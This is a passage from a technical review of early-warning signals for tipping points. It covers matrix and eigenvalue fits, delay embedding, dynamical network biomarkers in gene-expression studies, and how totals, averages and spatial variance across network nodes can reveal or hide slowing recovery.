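The number of entries in A grows with the square of the number of variables. For 50 metrics, A has 2,500 entries, and the constants and noise strengths bring the total to 2,600 parameters. The fit has to estimate every entry before anyone can calculate the eigenvalues. This weakens Williamson and Lenton's argument that the parameter count overstates the problem because the eigenvalues amount to only a few independent numbers per variable.

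For 50 series of pure noise, every true eigenvalue is zero, but random-matrix theory predicts estimates with sizes of up to about √(50/m), where m is the number of readings. This limit is 0.32 for 500 readings and 0.71 for 100. It approaches 1 as the number of readings falls towards the number of series, so a short record can make a threshold seem near when there is none.

One remedy is a sparse fit, such as the lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It suits systems in which each variable responds to only a few others. But the penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, which makes recovery look faster. Suppose the true coefficient of a single series with a variance of 1 rises from 0.95 to 0.98. A penalty that lowers the coefficient by 0.05 gives estimates of 0.90 and 0.93, so the recovery time appears to rise from 9.5 to 13.8 steps instead of from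 19.5 to 49.5.

Another remedy is to reduce the data first, for instance to a few principal components, and fit a smaller matrix A to those. If the slow direction has little variance, the reduction discards it. In the earlier example of two independent variables, keeping one component would leave only the widely fluctuating variable, and the analyst would find an eigenvalue of 0.1 instead of 0.95. Williamson and Lenton suggest keeping the few directions with the largest eigenvalues of A, but in the singular Hopf test that would remove the useful direction.

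Dynamic mode decomposition combines the reduction and the fit. It finds the strongest patterns in the data and estimates how they develop from one reading to the next. Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting instabilities in transient landforms and interconnected ecosystems*, used it on an Alaskan glacier that surged, meaning its flow suddenly became much faster. They had velocities for 337 points along the glacier's centre line and analysed the lower ones. A full A for all 337 points would have over 113,000 entries, but a three-year window contains only about 274 readings.

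Smith and colleagues compared states one year apart so that they didn't have to remove the seasonal cycle. The eigenvalues then describe how much of a deviation remains after a year. A regular seasonal cycle produces an eigenvalue near 1, so they had to distinguish it from any other eigenvalue approaching 1. They found growing instability well before the glacier surged, and used the eigenvectors to identify which stretches of the glacier contributed most.

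This evidence is promising but limited. Smith and colleagues tested several numbers of patterns and delays and chose settings that separated the seasonal eigenvalue cleanly from the rest. More delays also gave an earlier warning. Both glaciers in the study surged, so the study could not measure how often the method gives false alarms. In the analysis of single points, an eigenvalue passed 1 at least a year before each surge, although a system should already be unstable once an eigenvalue passes 1. Smith and colleagues caution that a single threshold is hard to define for a system that extends over space.

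### When a variable is missing

All these fits assume that the recorded variables determine what happens next, apart from noise. If a relevant variable isn't recorded, its influence persists from one reading to the next and distorts the fitted A.

In the example of two lakes on a river, the upper lake is nearing its threshold and recovers at a rate of 0.1, the lower lake recovers at a rate of 2, and disturbances act on both. The true recovery time is 10 units. An observer who records only the lower lake, once per unit of time, would find an autocorrelation of 0.80 and infer a recovery time of 4.6.

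Past readings of the lower lake can partly make up for missing readings of the upper one, because phosphorus flows from the upper lake into the lower. If the observer predicts the next value from the last two readings instead of one, the estimate rises to 7.2, and with three it rises to 8.7. If the lower lake were at risk and the observer recorded only the upper lake, no number of past readings would help.

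This use of past values is called delay embedding. By Takens's theorem, enough delayed values of almost any one observable can reconstruct the full state of a deterministic system, given unlimited data without noise. With many series, delays also add many coefficients. Predicting 50 metrics from three readings of each requires 7,500.

Ushio and colleagues (2018) instead measured as many of the interacting variables as possible. *Long-term ecosystem monitoring and empirical dynamic modeling provide a ‘dynamic’ view* describes how one diver counted the fish in Maizuru Bay, Japan, every two weeks for 12 years. The researchers used the multivariate S-map, which fits a separate linear model for each date and gives more weight to times when the community was in a similar state. The resulting eigenvalues indicated that the community was more stable in summer than in winter. The study followed normal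 seasonal changes and did not observe a community approaching collapse.

In *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions*, Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues (2023) combined the S-map with delay embedding to estimate the dominant eigenvalue from a single time series. They call this estimate the dynamical eigenvalue. It approaches +1 near a fold and −1 near a period-doubling bifurcation, where the system starts to alternate between high and low values. Near the discrete-time version of a Hopf bifurcation, it is a complex number whose absolute value approaches 1.

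Grziwotz and colleagues applied the method to five real transitions: a collapse of cyanobacteria in the laboratory, the onset of a voice, energy loss in plant cells deprived of oxygen, an ancient climate shift and a power blackout. Just before the transitions, the absolute value of the eigenvalue was 0.99, 0.99, 1.01, 0.91 and 0.99. They report that ordinary autocorrelation gave advance warning in four cases and variance in two.

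Grziwotz and colleagues argue that a dominant eigenvalue near 1 is meaningful without any earlier values for comparison. But the eigenvalue describes recovery per reading, so it depends on how often readings are taken. A system that recovers in one second has an eigenvalue of 0.99 if the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, however far it is from a threshold. Noise lowers the estimate, because pure noise has an eigenvalue of zero. All five systems tipped, so we can't tell from them how often a stable system would produce values near 1.

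A single time series was also not always enough. In a simulated population spread over eight connected patches, the estimate from one patch rose only slightly and never reached 1. When the researchers used the series from all eight patches instead of delayed values from one, the estimate reached 1 at the threshold.

### When the disturbances change

If disturbances weaken as a threshold approaches, variance can fall even though recovery is slowing. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, simulated a fold while reducing the noise strength from 0.2 to 0.06. This reduction alone divides the variance by 11. By the formula for the fold, the variance would return to its starting value only when less than 1 per cent of the original distance to the threshold was left.

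Their method estimates two functions from the changes between readings. The average change from a given state is the drift, which describes recovery, and the average squared change measures the noise. They fit a straight line to the drift near the resting state and take the recovery rate from its slope. With several variables, they fit a matrix of slopes and take the recovery rates from that. In the fold simulation, the method correctly showed recovery slowing and noise weakening. Autocorrelation also rose correctly, and weakening noise would not distort A in a vector autoregression. However, estimating the noise separately also shows why the variance fell.

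A model of ocean plankton was a harder test, because each population's disturbances were proportional to its size. The prey population approached a fold as ocean turbulence declined. Its autocorrelation rose, but its variance fell because the population was shrinking. Principal components and the first autocorrelation factor both pointed mainly to the predators, which recovered more slowly than the prey but whose recovery was not slowing further. The prey's eigenvalue gave the warning, although it was not the dominant one. Morr, Riechers and colleagues therefore recommend tracking all the eigenvalues, and note that tracking all the autocorrelation factors would be a good alternative.

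The method needs dense data. In the plankton test, each window contained 5,000 readings, 0.02 units apart. In a separate comparison with one variable, variance and autocorrelation needed shorter records than the drift estimate to detect a tenfold slowing. The drift estimate became less accurate with two variables, but it had an advantage when the slow direction mixed the recorded variables, because each variable then showed only part of the slowing. If an analyst already knows that one observable lies along the slow direction, its autocorrelation is more efficient.

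### Do eigenvectors give earlier warning?

Ngueuleweu Tiwang (2026) claims in *Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals* that the direction of an eigenvector reveals a coming transition before the eigenvalue does. The paper argues that a small change δ in a control parameter shifts the eigenvector in proportion to δ but the eigenvalue in proportion to δ², so the eigenvector moves first.

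This is wrong for eigenvalues in general. If the Jacobian changes by a small matrix ΔJ, the eigenvalue changes by wᵀΔJv, which is proportional to δ unless it is zero. The argument fails completely at a fold, where the recovery rate is 2√a, so the same step in a has a larger effect nearer the threshold. Lowering a from 1 to 0.99 reduces the rate by 0.5 per cent, while lowering it from 0.04 to 0.03 reduces it by 13 per cent.

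Near a fold, the eigenvector can change as quickly as the eigenvalue. The resting state moves in proportion to √a, and the Jacobian at that state changes with it, so both the eigenvalue and the eigenvector generally vary as √a. The system and the noise determine which change an observer notices first. In the lake with two joined basins, the slow direction does not rotate as the recovery rate falls to zero.

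The data do not support the claim. Instead of estimating an eigenvector, Ngueuleweu Tiwang uses 24 years of satellite data to estimate β, the supposed percentage change in humidity for a 1 per cent change in temperature. The fitted equation is log(humidity) = β·log(temperature) + noise. Because it has no constant term, β is roughly log(humidity) divided by log(temperature). For 16 grams of water per kilogram of air at 300 kelvin, that ratio is 0.49, the value reported for the tropics. Measuring the water in kilograms would change it to about −0.7, so β is not the universal, unit-free quantity that the paper describes.

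A simpler explanation for the reported lead of 14 to 24 months over autocorrelation is that the estimate of β at each date also uses later data, whereas the autocorrelation comes from a 24-month window. The two series are almost uncorrelated, and the paper does not test whether the leads could be due to chance. It also identifies no known transition that either signal could have predicted in the three regions.

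Six simulations with known transitions provide a more direct test. In the fold simulation, autocorrelation gave a warning 169 steps ahead and β gave none. Ngueuleweu Tiwang interprets this as evidence that β detects changes in coupling instead of loss of stability. In Stommel's ocean model, β's warning was already on when the simulation began, 200 steps before the transition, which explains its apparent 39-step lead.

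## Does rising correlation within a group of variables give warning?

Fitting a matrix to 50 metrics takes hundreds of readings from one system. Medical researchers often have measurements of thousands of genes but only a few samples at each stage of a disease, usually from different patients. Luonan Chen and colleagues proposed dynamical network biomarkers for such data in 2012. The method looks for a group of variables that fluctuate more strongly, and more closely together, shortly before the disease develops. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, a 2025 review, also shows applications to lakes and to the daily prices of interest-rate swaps.

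Near a threshold, Chen's team expected three changes in this dominant group. The standard deviation of its members rises, the correlation between them rises, and their correlation with all other variables falls. Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation*, give the composite index that combines the three:

I = SD_d × PCC_d / PCC_o

SD_d is the average standard deviation of the variables in the group. PCC_d is the average absolute correlation between two variables in the group, and PCC_o is the average absolute correlation between a variable in the group and one outside it.

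### What the theory predicts

The first two changes follow from the rank-one form of the covariance matrix, A·vvᵀ, where A = s_eff²/(2λ₁) grows as recovery slows. If variables i and j both have nonzero entries in v, their standard deviations grow in proportion to √A, and their correlation approaches

A·vᵢvⱼ / √(A·vᵢ² × A·vⱼ²) = ±1

In the lake with two joined basins, the correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.95 as the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, even though the channel between the basins does not change. A rising correlation is therefore not evidence that variables have begun to influence each other more.

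The third change also requires that the outside variable have no component in the slow direction and that it was correlated with the group beforehand. The first condition keeps the variable's variance and its covariance with the group bounded, so its correlation with the group shrinks in proportion to 1/√A. Without the second, there is no correlation to reduce.

The correlation between the two lakes on a river can rise or fall, depending on which lake is at risk. If the lower lake is at risk and its recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the upper lake is an outsider and the correlation falls from 0.22 to 0.10. If the upper lake is at risk, both lakes belong to the slow direction and the correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.89. In Masuda's cooperative systems, where every variable can influence every other, all variables eventually join the dominant group, leaving no outsiders.

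Even when the third change occurs, it can come late. In the example by Morr and colleagues, where X nears a fold and shares a source of noise with the steady variable Y, their correlation is 0.94 at a = 1, 0.96 at a = 0.09 and still 0.74 at a = 0.01.

When all three changes occur, the index grows in proportion to A, as does the variance of a single group member. The correlations therefore help mainly to identify the group and add little sensitivity. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025) found that covariances between nodes gave no better warning than variances in simulated networks. Like the variance, the index also rises when disturbances become stronger.

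### From gene activity to a score

The data usually come from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Researchers group the samples by disease stage or age and compare each group with healthy controls. They keep the genes whose activity varies unusually widely at some stage. Then they cluster these genes by correlation, score each cluster at every stage, and look for one whose score peaks before the disease appears.

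One of the original data sets came from the livers of 12 patients with chronic hepatitis B and 6 controls. According to Gorban and colleagues, standard deviation and correlation within the selected group of genes peaked at the third stage, just before the disease state, while correlation with other genes was lowest. Since the 12 patients were divided among several stages, each average is based on very few people.

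Koizumi, Oku and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying pre-disease signals before metabolic syndrome in mice by dynamical network biomarkers*, analysed 64 microarrays of fat tissue from mice. They compared a strain that develops obesity and high blood sugar with a healthy strain, weekly from three to seven weeks of age. They found 147 genes whose average standard deviation and correlation peaked at five weeks, whereas the disease usually appears at eight to twelve weeks.

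The selection was not very stable. When the researchers repeated it with one mouse left out, only about 75 of the 147 genes were selected again on average. Many of the genes are known for their role in sperm production, which has no obvious connection with obesity. Koizumi and colleagues suggest that existing gene databases may not capture what these genes do before a disease. Measurement noise is another possible explanation, because genes that are almost inactive in fat tissue give faint readings that vary widely after the usual logarithmic transformation.

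### Patients in place of readings

The variance of a time series measures how far one system strays from its resting state, whereas the variance across patients measures how much people differ. For the two to be equal, all patients at a stage must have the same resting values, recovery rates and distance to the threshold, and be subject to independent disturbances of the same strength. Each patient can then be treated as one reading from a very long record of a single system. These conditions are more plausible for inbred mice of the same age than for hospital patients.

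Patients at the same nominal stage may be at different points in the disease, and a mixture of healthy and sick patients can produce the expected peak in standard deviation and correlation. Suppose that the disease raises the activity of some genes by four standard deviations, without any slowing beforehand, and that these genes otherwise vary independently. When half the patients have changed, each gene's standard deviation is 2.2 times its normal value, and the correlation between any two of the genes is 0.8. Before anyone has changed, and after everyone has, the standard deviation is normal and the correlation is zero.

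Lag-1 autocorrelation could help rule this out, but Koizumi and colleagues note that it would require measuring the same individual repeatedly at impractically short intervals. In their experiments, they took tissue from each mouse only once.

### A group chosen for its score

A typical microarray study uses a few samples to select a small group from thousands of genes, then reports the group's score in the same samples, so some of that score is due to chance.

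Koizumi, Oku and colleagues (2020) measured part of this effect in *Suppression of Dynamical Network Biomarker Signals at the Predisease State*. The average absolute correlation between two independent variables is 0.64 with three samples, 0.50 with four and 0.42 with five. They subtract these values from their correlation score, because otherwise variables would seem more correlated in stages with fewer samples. The same effect makes PCC_o almost useless in small studies, since with five samples a fall in the true correlation from 0.22 to 0.10 would hardly change its expected value.

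The correction does not account for the search for the group, which in the mouse data covered 24,217 genes. If all of them were independent noise and there were five samples, any given gene would have a correlation beyond ±0.9 with about 900 others. The most variable 1%, about 240 genes, would have estimated standard deviations at least 1.8 times their true values. The same genes would look ordinary at the other ages. Filtering and clustering noise can therefore produce a group whose standard deviation and correlation peak at whichever stage the researcher used to select it.

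More elaborate searches do not remove this bias, because an algorithm that is better at maximising a score can also fit more chance variation. One such search, in Vafaee's (2016) *Using Multi-objective Optimization to Identify Dynamical Network Biomarkers as Early-warning Signals*, treats finding the group as an optimisation problem with several objectives. More samples would help, and *CoGA*, a software package for comparing gene networks, recommends at least 20 for estimating which genes are active together.

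The most direct check is to choose the genes in one set of animals and calculate their score in another. Koizumi and colleagues came close in the 2020 study by giving the obese strain a traditional herbal medicine from three weeks of age. At five weeks, the average standard deviation of the same 147 genes was 45 per cent of its value in untreated mice, and their corrected correlation was 7.4 per cent of its untreated value. The treated mice also weighed less and had lower blood glucose at seven weeks.

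Koizumi and colleagues conclude that the medicine suppressed the warning signal. But they appear to have selected the genes using the same untreated mice. Genes chosen for their high score in one set of mice would probably score lower in any other set, with or without treatment. A second untreated group could have shown how much of the fall the medicine caused.

### Testing the genes in flies

*Integration of Dynamical Network Biomarkers, Control Theory and Drosophila Model* (Akagi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the selected genes affect metabolism. The team ranked the 147 genes by their entries in the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix at five weeks, took the top ten, and dropped two that do not code for proteins. They then reduced the activity of the fruit fly counterparts of six of the remaining eight genes in the flies' fat tissue.

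Flies on a high-fat diet normally survive starvation longer. Reducing the activity of one gene, *vasa*, consistently removed this advantage in males but had no significant effect in females. This is notable because *vasa*, called *Ddx4* in mice, is best known for its role in egg and sperm cells. Akagi and colleagues also found more fat cells with active *DDX4* in people with a body mass index above 40.

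This suggests that at least one of the unexpected genes matters in fat tissue, but it does not test early warning. Akagi and colleagues did not test randomly chosen genes, so we have no baseline for the rate of one in six.

The ranking has a theoretical weakness. The leading eigenvector estimates only v, but the effect of strengthening a gene's self-regulation on the dominant eigenvalue depends on that gene's entries in both v and the left eigenvector w. When the upper lake on the river is at risk, the lower lake also fluctuates more, but treating the lower lake would not help the upper one. Akagi and colleagues present the ranking only as a way to narrow the candidates, and note that it cannot show whether to suppress or stimulate a gene.

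### Confounding

Even a group of variables chosen in advance can give a false warning if patients and controls differ in age, diet or medication. In *Extension of Dynamic Network Biomarker using the propensity score method*, Shinoda and Kawaguchi (2025) simulated 100 people in two groups, with three background characteristics that influenced both which group a person was in and two measured variables. Group membership had no effect on the measured variables, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have found a difference between the groups in about 5 per cent of the 10,000 simulations.

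When the background characteristics also affected the size of the random variation, the test for a difference in variance gave a false positive in 14 per cent of simulations, and the correlation test did so in 9.6 per cent. When the random variation was constant, both rates were below 6 per cent, so confounding of average levels alone had little effect on false positives.

Shinoda and Kawaguchi recommend propensity score matching, which pairs people who had a similar estimated probability of belonging to the first group. Matching on all three characteristics reduced both error rates to 5.4 per cent but also cut the average sample from 100 to 51. A study with five patients per stage is too small to lose half its patients, and researchers can match only on characteristics they have recorded. In simulations where the characteristics influenced only the random variation, matching on all three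 raised the false positive rate to 30 per cent for both tests. Shinoda and Kawaguchi do not explain this result.

### Scoring a single patient

Doctors need a warning for one person rather than for a group. *Quantifying critical states of complex diseases using single-sample dynamic network biomarkers* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2017) adapts the approach to a single sample. Such methods typically add the patient's sample to a reference group of healthy people and measure how much the correlations change.

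Suppose two genes are uncorrelated in 20 healthy people. Adding one patient in whom both are three standard deviations above average raises the correlation to about 0.3. The increase shows that the patient's values are unusual, but one sample cannot show whether they are fluctuating or have settled at a new level. A patient who is already ill could produce the same result.

Researchers have developed many versions. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Early Warning Signal of Influenza A Disease*, selected 144 genes and identified the seventh time period of an influenza data set as the state before disease. *Identifying critical state of complex diseases by single-sample Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a sample shifts the distribution of gene activity. In data on acute lung injury, its score peaked at eight hours, and the peak remained in six repetitions that each left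 out some of the data. A single sample therefore probably did not cause the peak, but the repetitions shared most of their data, so they were not independent tests. Later versions use local network enrichment or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure of distance between distributions.

### When correlation falls again

Gorban and colleagues began studying correlations under stress in 1987, long before the term dynamical network biomarker existed. They draw correlation graphs, in which each point is a measured trait and a line joins two traits if their correlation exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7. The weight of the graph, G, is the sum of the absolute correlations above the threshold.

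One study measured six enzymes in people who had moved to the Far North of Russia six months earlier. G was 5.81 for the 54 who had fallen ill while adapting and 1.36 for the 98 who had stayed healthy. The summed variance, with each enzyme scaled to an average of 1, was also higher in those who had fallen ill, at 1.20 compared with 0.39. These groups are much larger than in most gene studies, but the measurements came after the illnesses, so the differences are a sign of strain rather than a forecast.

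Gorban and colleagues report that correlations between a patient's measurements rise as the patient's condition worsens but fall again near death, while variance continues to rise. Low correlation can therefore mean either good health or imminent death. In a study of more than 100 heart attack patients, correlations between heart and blood measurements grew steadily over ten days in those who survived. In those who died, they stayed low apart from a brief increase on the seventh day. The average measurements did not differ significantly between the two groups.

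This seems to conflict with the hepatitis data, where the standard deviation and the correlation both fell after the third stage. Gorban and colleagues suggest the difference may come from data processing. They divide each variable by its mean, while Chen's team used the original values. If gene activity declines after the transition, absolute variation can fall while relative variation rises. Gorban and colleagues call the evidence on what happens near death ambiguous and ask for more data.

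The choice of variables can also determine whether correlation appears to rise or fall. Among 100 genes in muscle tissue, 85 pairs were strongly correlated in 22 boys with early Duchenne muscular dystrophy, compared with 133 pairs in 14 controls. But a small group of muscle-development genes was correlated only in the patients.

### How proponents respond

Supporters of the method argue that conventional comparisons of average levels miss the state before disease. *Hallmarks of the pre-disease state*, published in 2026, calls for "fluctuation studies" of how molecules vary together as a disease develops. The heart attack data support the narrower point that correlations can differ when averages do not. *Toward A Pre-disease State-centered New Paradigm in Multi-omics Research*, also from 2026, acknowledges that separating biological signals from noise remains a major challenge, and proposes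 building causal models from time series. Such models would address the problem of using different patients in place of repeated readings from one patient, but they require repeated measurements, which most studies lack.

In *It is Useful to Analyze Correlation Graphs* (2022), Gorban and colleagues defend the usefulness of correlations without relying on a threshold. They describe dynamical network biomarkers as a further development of their own approach, but call the bifurcation behind them a "useful metaphor" because nobody has observed the underlying dynamical system. Their alternative explanation is that organisms have a limited capacity to adapt, and a single harmful factor comes to dominate many traits at once. Correlation and variance would then rise under stress even with no abrupt transition ahead.

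## What is lost when components are added up or averaged?

Computing correlations and eigenvectors requires a separate record for each component, but many monitoring programmes keep only a total or an average, such as the biomass of a whole meadow. Whether a total or average shows slowing down depends on how the components move relative to each other as they recover.

Near a threshold, the variance of a sum of the components with weights g is roughly A(gᵀv)², where v is the slow direction and A grows as recovery slows. In a total, every weight is 1, so gᵀv is the sum of the entries of v. If all N entries equal 1/√N, then (gᵀv)² is N, the largest possible value. If the positive and negative entries cancel, (gᵀv)² is zero, and the total gives no warning however slowly the components recover.

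### Two competitors

Suppose that two components each recover at a rate of 1 on their own, and that a rise in either pushes the other down with strength c:

dx₁ = −(x₁ + c·x₂) dt + √2 dW₁

dx₂ = −(c·x₁ + x₂) dt + √2 dW₂

With independent noise of strength √2, the covariance matrix is the inverse of M, the matrix with 1 on its diagonal and c elsewhere. The sum recovers at the rate 1 + c and the difference at the rate 1 − c. The threshold is therefore at c = 1, and the slow direction is along (1, −1), where one component rises by as much as the other falls.

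| c | Slowest recovery rate | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | Variance of each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 20 | 5.26 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.05 | 5.26 |

As c rises from 0 to 0.9, the variance of the difference grows tenfold, while the variance of the sum almost halves. The sum's autocorrelation between readings one time unit apart also falls, from 0.37 to 0.15. An observer who recorded only the sum would conclude that the system was becoming more stable.

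In the last row, c is negative, so the components support each other. The slow direction is now proportional to (1, 1), which makes the total the best observable, as in the lake with two joined basins. The variance of a single component is the same for c = 0.9 and c = −0.9. It rises only half as much as the variance of the best combination, but an observer can use it without knowing whether the components compete or cooperate.

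Ecologists found a similar cancellation while studying why diverse communities are stable. Ives, Gross and Klug (1999) showed in *Stability and variability in competitive communities* that competition can change how much individual species vary without affecting how much the whole community varies.

Adding up components can hide a warning signal, as a standard competition model shows. Suppose two identical species each grow at rate r when rare, and each individual reduces the other species' growth by α times as much as it reduces its own species' growth. After a small disturbance from equilibrium, total biomass recovers at rate r whatever the value of α, while the difference between the two species' biomasses recovers at rate r(1 − α)/(1 + α). If independent disturbances affect each species in proportion to its biomass, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increases each species' variance, relative to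 its squared mean, tenfold, but leaves the relative variance of total biomass unchanged. Total biomass would therefore give no warning that the species can no longer coexist stably once α reaches 1.

Meng, Luo and colleagues looked for this cancellation in 34 grassland experiments in *Stabilizing effects of biodiversity arise from species-specific dynamics rather than interspecific interactions*. They compared the biomass of mixed plots with the biomass predicted from monocultures of the same species, assuming no interactions. Interactions made individual species more variable but less synchronised, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The cancellation is exact only in symmetric communities, and these grasslands were not known to be approaching a threshold. The experiments therefore show that totals can hide changes in their parts, but they do not show that anyone has missed a collapse this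 way.

*Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) supports monitoring components separately. The experiment compared replicate laboratory cultures of two interacting populations. Variation in a single population's density between replicates gave warning of the tipping point, even for the producer, whose average density was increasing. The experiment also suggested that some other single-species indicators may fail when species interact.

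### Averaging out measurement errors

When the components do move together, averaging makes a rise in variance much easier to detect. Suppose 100 components share a slow fluctuation whose variance rises from 1 to 5, and each reading has an independent measurement error with a variance of 20. The variance of a single component rises by only 19 per cent, from 21 to 25, which is easy to miss. Averaging all 100 preserves the shared fluctuation but divides the error variance by 100, so the variance of the average rises from 1.2 to 5.2.

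Errors that the components share do not average out. If a tenth of the error variance came from a common source, such as a drifting calibration, the variance of the average would rise only from 3.2 to 7.2.

### Dilution

The benefit disappears if only a few components are approaching their own thresholds. If 100 independent components each have a variance of 1, and the variances of three of them rise to 10, the variance of the total rises from 100 to 127. With 50 independent readings, the standard error of a variance is about 20 per cent, so this 27 per cent rise could easily be chance. The rise is even harder to detect if the components also respond to a shared influence. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the total starts with a variance of 5,050, and the same increase of 27 raises it by half a per cent.

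Suppose k of N components take part in the slow direction equally and with the same sign, and all N have equal, independent background fluctuations. The ratio of signal to background in the total is then k²/N times the ratio in one participating component, so the total is better to watch when k is greater than √N. With 100 components, the ratio is 25 times larger in the total if 50 take part, the same if ten do, and about 11 times smaller if three do.

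In ecological communities, the slow direction may involve mainly rare species. In *Correlations at criticality in ecological communities*, Goldberg and Shnerb (2026) model competitors whose growth rates fluctuate with the environment. A species that interacts little with the others recovers at a rate equal to its abundance n, and the size of the disturbances to it is also proportional to n. Its variance is proportional to the squared disturbance size divided by the recovery rate, or n²/n = n. A species with an abundance of 0.01 therefore recovers 100 times more slowly than one with an abundance of 1, but has a hundredth of the variance and hardly affects the community total.

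They also measure how visible the slow direction is in the species that take part in it, by dividing the variance it adds to a typical participant by the average variance per species from all other directions. In an artificial community of 60 species, they slowed one direction while holding the other recovery rates fixed. The ratio became large, and the correlations between participating species approached ±1, as the rank-one formula predicts.

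The ratio stayed near 1 in communities that came close to instability by less artificial routes. Goldberg and Shnerb simulated random sets of species, communities assembled by immigration and communities that evolved by repeated diversification. The assembled and evolved communities came closer to the threshold, but the processes that slowed one direction also slowed many others, so the background grew with the signal. Even the strongest correlation between two species typically levelled off near 0.6. This weakens the case for warnings based on correlations between species in such communities, although Goldberg and Shnerb expect slow recovery to remain visible in correlations over time.

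### Averaging the data or the indicators

An analyst with separate records can calculate each component's variance before averaging. Variances are never negative, so they cannot cancel. For the two competitors, the variance of the averaged data falls from 0.5 to 0.26 as c rises to 0.9, while the average of the two variances rises from 1 to 5.26. The average of the two autocorrelations also rises, from 0.37 to 0.87.

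Averaging the indicators makes a diluted signal easier to detect, although it does not prevent the dilution. If three of 100 independent components become ten times as variable, the average variance rises by only 27 per cent. But its standard error before the rise is about 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single variance, because it combines 100 separate estimates. Measurement error, however, remains in every variance, so in the earlier example with 100 noisy components, the average variance would rise by 19 per cent, the same as the variance of a single component.

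Averaging variances also requires comparable units, whereas autocorrelations have no units. *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s* (Boulton, Lenton and Boers) describes an earlier comparison of tropical forests that calculated autocorrelation for each grid cell and then took the mean. Such averages did well in Weinans and colleagues' comparison of 13 indicators, but they require a long record for every component.

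### One snapshot of many nodes

Another approach is to measure every node of a network once and calculate the variance across nodes. Repeating this as conditions change gives a warning signal without a long record from any node. Masuda proves that the expected value of this spatial variance is exactly the sum of two parts. The structural part is the variance of the nodes' resting values. The fluctuation part is

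(sum of the nodes' variances − variance of the total/N)/(N − 1)

Spatial variance is calculated by subtracting the mean across nodes, which removes movements that all nodes share. For the two competitors, the fluctuation part of spatial variance rises from 1 to 10 as c goes from 0 to 0.9, but falls to 0.53 as c goes from 0 to −0.9. Spatial variance therefore works in exactly the cases where the total fails.

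This holds for any number of nodes. Let ρ be the square of the sum of v's entries, divided by N, which lies between 0 and 1. The growing term in the variance of the average is proportional to ρ, and the growing term in the spatial variance is proportional to 1 − ρ. Tracking both variances therefore covers every slow direction that disturbances excite.

On a regular grid of identical, mutually supporting nodes, all nodes have equal weight in the slow direction and ρ is 1, so the spatial variance stays finite up to the threshold, although it can still rise before then. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, simulated a grid of 100 nodes and counted the coefficient of variation across nodes as successful in eight of ten scenarios.

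More nodes do not necessarily make a snapshot more reliable. If 1,000 nodes fluctuate independently, the standard deviation of their spatial variance is about 4.5 per cent of its mean. But near a threshold, one shared random amplitude drives all the nodes, so the snapshot contains little more than a single draw of that amplitude. Masuda shows that the standard deviation then approaches √2 times the mean, or 141 per cent of it, for any number of nodes. Only more snapshots, taken far enough apart in time, reduce this uncertainty.

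The structural part can also mislead, because resting values may become more similar as a threshold approaches. MacLaren and colleagues show this in a network whose nodes each have a low and a high stable state. Nodes with more links receive more support from their neighbours and rest at higher values. As the links weaken, all nodes lose support and their values converge, so the spatial variance falls even though the high state is about to collapse. If uniform stress drives the collapse instead, the values of nodes with few links fall further below the rest, and the spatial variance rises.

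### Subtracting each node's baseline

In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) try to reduce this problem by subtracting from each node's value its average far from the threshold. They tested the method on 40 networks in ten scenarios, using models of two-state nodes, mutually beneficial species, epidemics and gene regulation. Each simulation covered 100 values of the control parameter, and they calculated the baseline averages from the first five.

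With the baseline subtracted, the spatial variance, averaged over the networks, rose towards the threshold in all ten scenarios. Bandara and colleagues also tested whether the rise became steeper, as expected from slowing down. In the four scenarios with weakening links, the raw variance passed this test in at most 20 per cent of networks. The baseline-subtracted variance passed in at least 85 per cent of networks in eight of the ten scenarios, and in 60 per cent in the worst scenario. Using a random fifth of the nodes gave nearly the same results as using all of them.

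Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it makes nodes with different units comparable, but nodes with baselines close to zero can then dominate the result. Subtraction worked better overall. Skewness, kurtosis and Moran's I (a measure of similarity between neighbours) remained unreliable with either method.

These results are weaker evidence of slowing down than they appear. Masuda shows that subtracting the baseline leaves the fluctuation part intact, replaces the structural part with the variance of the nodes' displacements (how far each resting value has moved since the baseline), and adds a constant for the error in the baseline. The displacements can easily outweigh the fluctuations. In the two-state model, an isolated node starts with a resting value of 5 and a recovery rate of 8. When stress has reduced that rate to 0.8, the resting value has moved by 0.73, but the standard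 deviation of the fluctuations is only 0.08. If the nodes' displacements differ by about a tenth, they contribute as much to the spatial variance as the fluctuations do. The other three models have much weaker noise, so much of the reported rise probably comes from resting values moving apart.

Resting values can also move apart without any threshold, as they did in the control model that Chen and colleagues used to test the leading eigenvalue. If each node responds in proportion to the control parameter, but some respond more strongly than others, the variance of the displacements grows with the square of the change in the parameter. The variance would therefore rise ever more steeply, and would probably pass the test for steepening, even if the system never tips. Bandara and colleagues simulated only systems with a tipping point, so they could not measure how often this causes false alarms.

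The same problem affects their comparison with ordinary monitoring. In all ten scenarios, one snapshot of the network at each value of the control parameter gave a more consistent rise than the variance of 200 readings from a single node. But a single node's variance measures only fluctuations, while the snapshots also reflect shifts in the nodes' resting values. Subtracting each node's current average would remove these shifts, but estimating that average requires repeated readings of every node.

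## Which parts of a network should be watched?

An observer who cannot record every node of a network can watch a few sentinel nodes, chosen to represent the rest. Engineers face a similar choice when they place sensors in a machine or a chemical plant. Their theory of observability covers how to work out the value of every state variable from a few measurements, which is a harder task than early warning.

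### Reconstructing everything

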